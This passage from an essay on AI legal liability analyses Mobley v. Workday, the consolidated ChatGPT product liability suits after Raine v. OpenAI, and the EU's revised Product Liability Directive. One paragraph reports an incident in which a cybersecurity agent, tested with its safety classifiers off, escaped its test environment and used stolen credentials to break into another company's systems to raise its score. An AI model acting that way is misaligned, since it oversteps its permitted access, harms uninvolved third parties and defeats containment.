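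The argument about configuration bears more directly on where a model can be constrained. Retraining the shared software would do little if the bias comes from each employer's settings, but only Workday can remove bias that comes from a component every customer shares. In 2024, Lin found it plausible that the bias came from a shared component, since employers in many industries had rejected Mobley, but she was assessing allegations, not evidence. She will hear the new motions on 9 March 2027.

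### What Workday changed

Workday has published more about its testing since the lawsuit began. Its *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* summarises an outside firm's analysis, finished in March 2026, of a feature that grades applicants from A to D. The firm used impact ratios, which divide one group's rate of success by another's. If 30% of women and 40% of men received a top grade, the ratio would be 0.75. The firm found no evidence of disparate impact.

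The sample covered only people who applied to Workday itself over six months, for the five most popular kinds of job, in the New York City area. Workday cautions that other employers' results may differ. The description mentions gender and race but not age or disability, although age is the basis of the nationwide claim. New York City requires by law that some automated hiring tools undergo bias audits. This may explain the choice of location better than a lawsuit in California does, although Workday doesn't concede that the law covers Spotlight.

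In June 2025 Workday (2025) also announced that it had met ISO 42001, an international standard for how companies manage AI, and that an outside body had confirmed its alignment with US government guidance on AI risk. The announcement came less than a month after Lin expanded the case, probably too soon for the ruling to have caused it. Such standards cover a company's procedures, and a company can follow good procedures without changing a model.

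Workday has done other testing that outsiders can't see. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that the company did not have to give the applicants its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, advise other companies to put their lawyers in charge of testing so that it receives the same protection.

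That advice is good for the companies but bad for their customers. Liability gives a vendor a reason to test its software, and the vendor may well fix what it finds. But if it keeps the results confidential to protect itself in court, employers can't use them to choose the fairest product, and vendors have less reason to compete on fairness. The magistrate judge did order Workday to hand over the workforce reports it files with the government, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff.

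There is no public evidence that Workday has retrained a model because of the case. Its contracts may also pass much of the cost back to employers. Chang writes that Workday already negotiates indemnities with its more than 10,000 business customers. In Chang's view, this is how the system should work: the law establishes who is liable first, and the parties bargain from there. But if an employer had agreed to cover Workday's losses, Workday would have less reason to improve the software.

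A vendor could also reduce its exposure by changing its role. Another hiring company, Eightfold, only recommends candidates to a human recruiter. When applicants sued it in January 2026, their lawyers relied on laws about credit and background reports rather than the agency theory. Chang argues that a human's final say shouldn't protect a vendor if recruiters almost never overrule the software. Courts may agree, but a vendor that has recruiters make the rejections instead of its software gains a new legal argument without changing its model.

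### Does the theory reach general-purpose developers?

Workday is more like a staffing agency than like OpenAI. It designed a product to screen job applicants, sold it to employers for that purpose, and built or bought the models inside it. A developer that sells access to a general-purpose model has not agreed to screen applicants for its customers.

Suppose an employer writes a system prompt that turns a rented model into a CV screener. Unlike Lin's spreadsheet, the model takes part in the decision. But the employer designed the screening process, and the developer may not know it exists. Hilbert thinks agency law works well between a deployer and its AI, but finds it unclear how it extends to the company that trained the model. Chang is more definite about models whose weights anyone can download. If an employer runs such a model itself, the publisher has accepted no task from the employer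 and isn't its agent.

The theory also depends on the word "agent" in employment statutes. No similar provision would help an airline passenger who wanted to sue the developer of a support bot. California's job discrimination regulations, updated in October 2025, now define an agent to include anyone who performs an employer's traditional functions through an automated system, but they too apply only to employment.

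### ChatGPT after *Raine v. OpenAI*

In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, who had died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Many similar claims followed, and in February 2026 a California court agreed to handle twelve of them together, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, among eight of the cases.

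*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that there were about two dozen lawsuits by July and that the claimants' lawyers expected 50 or more. The litigation may last for years. In August the judge was still appointing the lawyers who will lead it, according to *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (MLex, 2026).

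OpenAI began changing ChatGPT long before that. The changes after Raine's family sued affected several layers.

| Change | Where it acts | Changes the chat model's weights? | Reaches other firms that rent the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parental controls | A teenager's ChatGPT account | No | No |
| Age prediction | A separate system that estimates whether a user is a minor | No | No |
| Routing | Sends sensitive conversations to a different model | No | No |
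| Retraining | The model's responses to people in distress | Yes | Yes, once they adopt the new version |

Parental controls and age prediction determine which version of the service a user gets. They don't protect adults, and three of the five people in the wrongful-death claims were adults. Routing sensitive conversations to a different model protects adults too, but only if the system recognises that a conversation has become sensitive. It also requires a model already trained to handle such conversations better.

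Retraining is the only change in the table that would help users of another company's app. In Brian Hood's case, by contrast, OpenAI simply blocked his name. The evidence that the retraining worked comes mainly from OpenAI, which scored the model's answers against its own definition of a good response. Such a test can show that a new model follows the company's guidance more often than the old one did, but not whether fewer people came to harm or whether the guidance was right.

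OpenAI may have chosen a deeper fix this time because a filter would not have worked. A filter can look for "Brian Hood", but people express despair in too many ways for a list of phrases to cover, often gradually over a long conversation. A model can also learn a general rule for responding well, such as taking talk of suicide seriously and directing the person to help, whereas no general rule would have supplied the correction Hood needed. The kind of harm may therefore explain where OpenAI made the fix at least as well as the size of the legal threat does.

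### How the form of a claim affects the fix

Many claimants argue that ChatGPT is a defective product, so they can argue for strict liability as well as negligence. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes two lawsuits that argue both, one over the death of Suzanne Adams and the other over the death of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed her and himself. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause the lawsuit over Soelberg's death while the one over Adams's death went ahead.

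Hilbert reports that courts in related cases have mostly looked for defects in individual features. In a case against Meta and other social media companies, the judge allowed claims about beauty filters, failures to verify age and designs that keep people scrolling. She held that a federal law protecting platforms from liability for publishing other people's content did not cover these design choices. In at least one case, against the chatbot company Character Technologies, the court treated an entire chatbot as a product.

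The feature-by-feature approach probably favours surface fixes. A company can answer a claim that its chatbot lacked age checks by adding them, but if the alleged defect is that the chatbot agrees with whatever a distressed user believes, the company has to change how the model behaves. A claimant who challenges the chatbot as a whole can make both arguments.

When harm seems imminent, a court may need a remedy that works immediately. In April 2026 a woman told a California court that ChatGPT had fuelled her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order restricted one user and did not change the model, though retraining could not have protected her that week.

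### Other reasons OpenAI might have acted

OpenAI made these changes before any court had ruled against it, but the prospect of a judgment may have influenced them. A company facing a claim over a teenager's death has to expect large damages, a long examination of its internal documents and more claims if nothing changes.

But the lawsuit also publicized what had happened, and it is hard to separate the effect of the publicity from the effect of the legal claim. Parents who read about the case might have cancelled their subscriptions, and politicians might have demanded action. Cursor's quick response to angry customers showed that a company can change its product without facing a legal claim.

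Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that Florida's attorney general has accused OpenAI of facilitating a deadly shooting at Florida State University. The attorney general has proposed a law that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and monitorship on companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes. Monitorship, in which an outsider supervises a company from within, could affect training more directly than damages, because a monitor can ask how the company builds and tests its models.

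California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, following alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's models and agents. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about safety. The claim is unusual because it concerns conduct before a model has any customers, so a deployer's filters would not address it.

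Hilbert describes an incident that shows why this stage matters. Researchers were testing a cybersecurity agent with its safety classifiers off to measure its raw ability. The agent escaped its test environment and used stolen credentials to enter an unrelated company's systems, taking roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days to try to improve its test score. Only the containment and the model's own training could have stopped it without the classifiers, and both failed to.

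OpenAI also has its own standards. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. No customer could have sued over the model, because nobody outside the company had used it. Fear of later claims may have influenced the standards, but a company worried about losing control of its models has reasons to test them even without the threat of lawsuits.

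OpenAI's retraining can't separate these causes, because the behaviour that led to lawsuits was also the behaviour that led to headlines.

### The EU's revised product liability directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive removes some obstacles claimants face in these cases. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, once member states have written it into national law.

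The claimant must show that the product was defective, meaning that it didn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Among the several factors courts will consider, Blycha and colleagues pick out two that matter for AI. These are how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, and its ability to keep learning or acquire new features after it goes on sale. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that was safe on the day of release will stay safe.

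A firm that makes a defective component can be liable alongside the firm that makes the finished product. A model inside another company's app probably counts as a component. The model's developer has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the app or in the app maker's instructions to the developer. Developers would use this defence often, and courts would have to decide whether the model or the system prompt was at fault.

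Liability is joint, so the injured person can recover the full amount from either firm. Suppose a small company builds a sleep-advice app on a rented model, and the app recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. The user suffers €400,000 of harm, and a court finds both the app and the model defective. If the company has only €50,000, the developer must pay the other €350,000. Hay and Spier propose a similar rule for users who can't pay in full.

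The outcome is different if the deployer is rich. The directive prevents firms from using a contract to escape liability to an injured person, but they can still agree between themselves who ultimately pays. OpenAI's business terms already require customers to cover claims related to their applications. A large airline could end up paying the developer's share, so the directive gives developers the strongest incentive to improve models that small deployers use.

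The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible, and can presume the product defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link where the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, as long as the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A developer that has kept careful records of training and testing will find these presumptions easier to rebut, so developers have a reason to document their work as well as make it safe.

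### Why *Moffatt* falls outside the directive

People can claim compensation under the directive for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data, but not for purely financial loss. Moffatt paid too much for two flights and suffered no injury, so he couldn't have used a law like this one against Air Canada or anyone who supplied its chatbot. The directive also doesn't cover damage to reputation or discrimination, so it wouldn't help the Munich publishers or Mobley.

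A case like Raine's fits the directive's purpose much better, because it concerns a death. A developer might still object that the harm came from words. The directive's preamble states that information is not a product, so a publisher isn't strictly liable for bad advice in an e-book. A chatbot's advice looks a lot like information, but the software that generates it is a product. A claimant would argue that the defect was not in any one sentence but in how the software behaved, for example that it kept encouraging a suicidal user. No court has had to decide this under the new rules.

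The directive therefore puts the most pressure on developers over dangerous advice and very little over false statements about fares, refunds or people's pasts. For example, it gives developers good reason to train models to be careful with questions about medicines, but no new reason to stop models from inventing an airline's refund policy.

### Can developers foresee how others use their models?

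Developers object that they can't predict every use of a general-purpose model, and the UK taskforce accepted a version of this argument. If the law held developers responsible anyway, they might ban the riskiest uses in their terms of service, which would reduce their liability without making the model any safer.

Blycha and colleagues offer a partial answer in discussing firms that deploy AI agents. Under the law, the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but not exactly how it would happen. A firm that knows its agents sometimes exceed their instructions therefore can't defend itself by arguing that it didn't expect a particular mistake. This applies at least as well to developers, who know their models' typical failures better than deployers do.

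It is difficult to decide how broadly to describe the harm. Every developer can foresee that its model will sometimes write something false. If that were enough for liability, developers would be responsible for nearly every error, a result the Georgia court rejected in *Walters*. A narrower description, such as "encourages suicidal users in long conversations", is more useful because a developer can test for that behavior and train against it.

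Developers also see patterns that are too rare for their customers to notice. Hilbert cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With 900 million weekly users, that is about 630,000 people, enough for OpenAI to study and to test a remedy on. If a small company with 2,000 weekly users had a similar mix of users, it would expect one or two such cases a week. It would probably never notice them, so it couldn't foresee much from its own records.

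The usual reply to the foreseeability objection is that only the developer can change the weights. This is mostly true of rented models, but deployers can retrain models whose weights anyone can download. Even when only the developer can retrain a model, retraining isn't necessarily the right solution. If an airline's bot quotes wrong prices because it relies on out-of-date documents, retraining the model would not correct the prices.

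Hilbert proposes dividing responsibility by layer. The developer would be responsible for the model's general dispositions and known failure modes, and the deployer for its own prompts, safeguards and choice of audience. Each party's share of the loss would increase with how specific its decisions were and how easily it could have foreseen the result. Under this scheme, the airline would be mostly responsible for an invented refund rule, and the developer for a model's habit of agreeing with deluded users, even if another company's app displayed the words.

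Hilbert admits that the scheme leaves gaps, including how to prove fault inside an opaque model and how to divide a loss among many firms. *Mobley* shows how hard proving fault can be. The applicants have spent nearly four years trying to establish how Workday's software affects older people, and they don't have the company's bias tests or its customers' data. The EU's disclosure rules might have helped them, but those rules don't cover discrimination.
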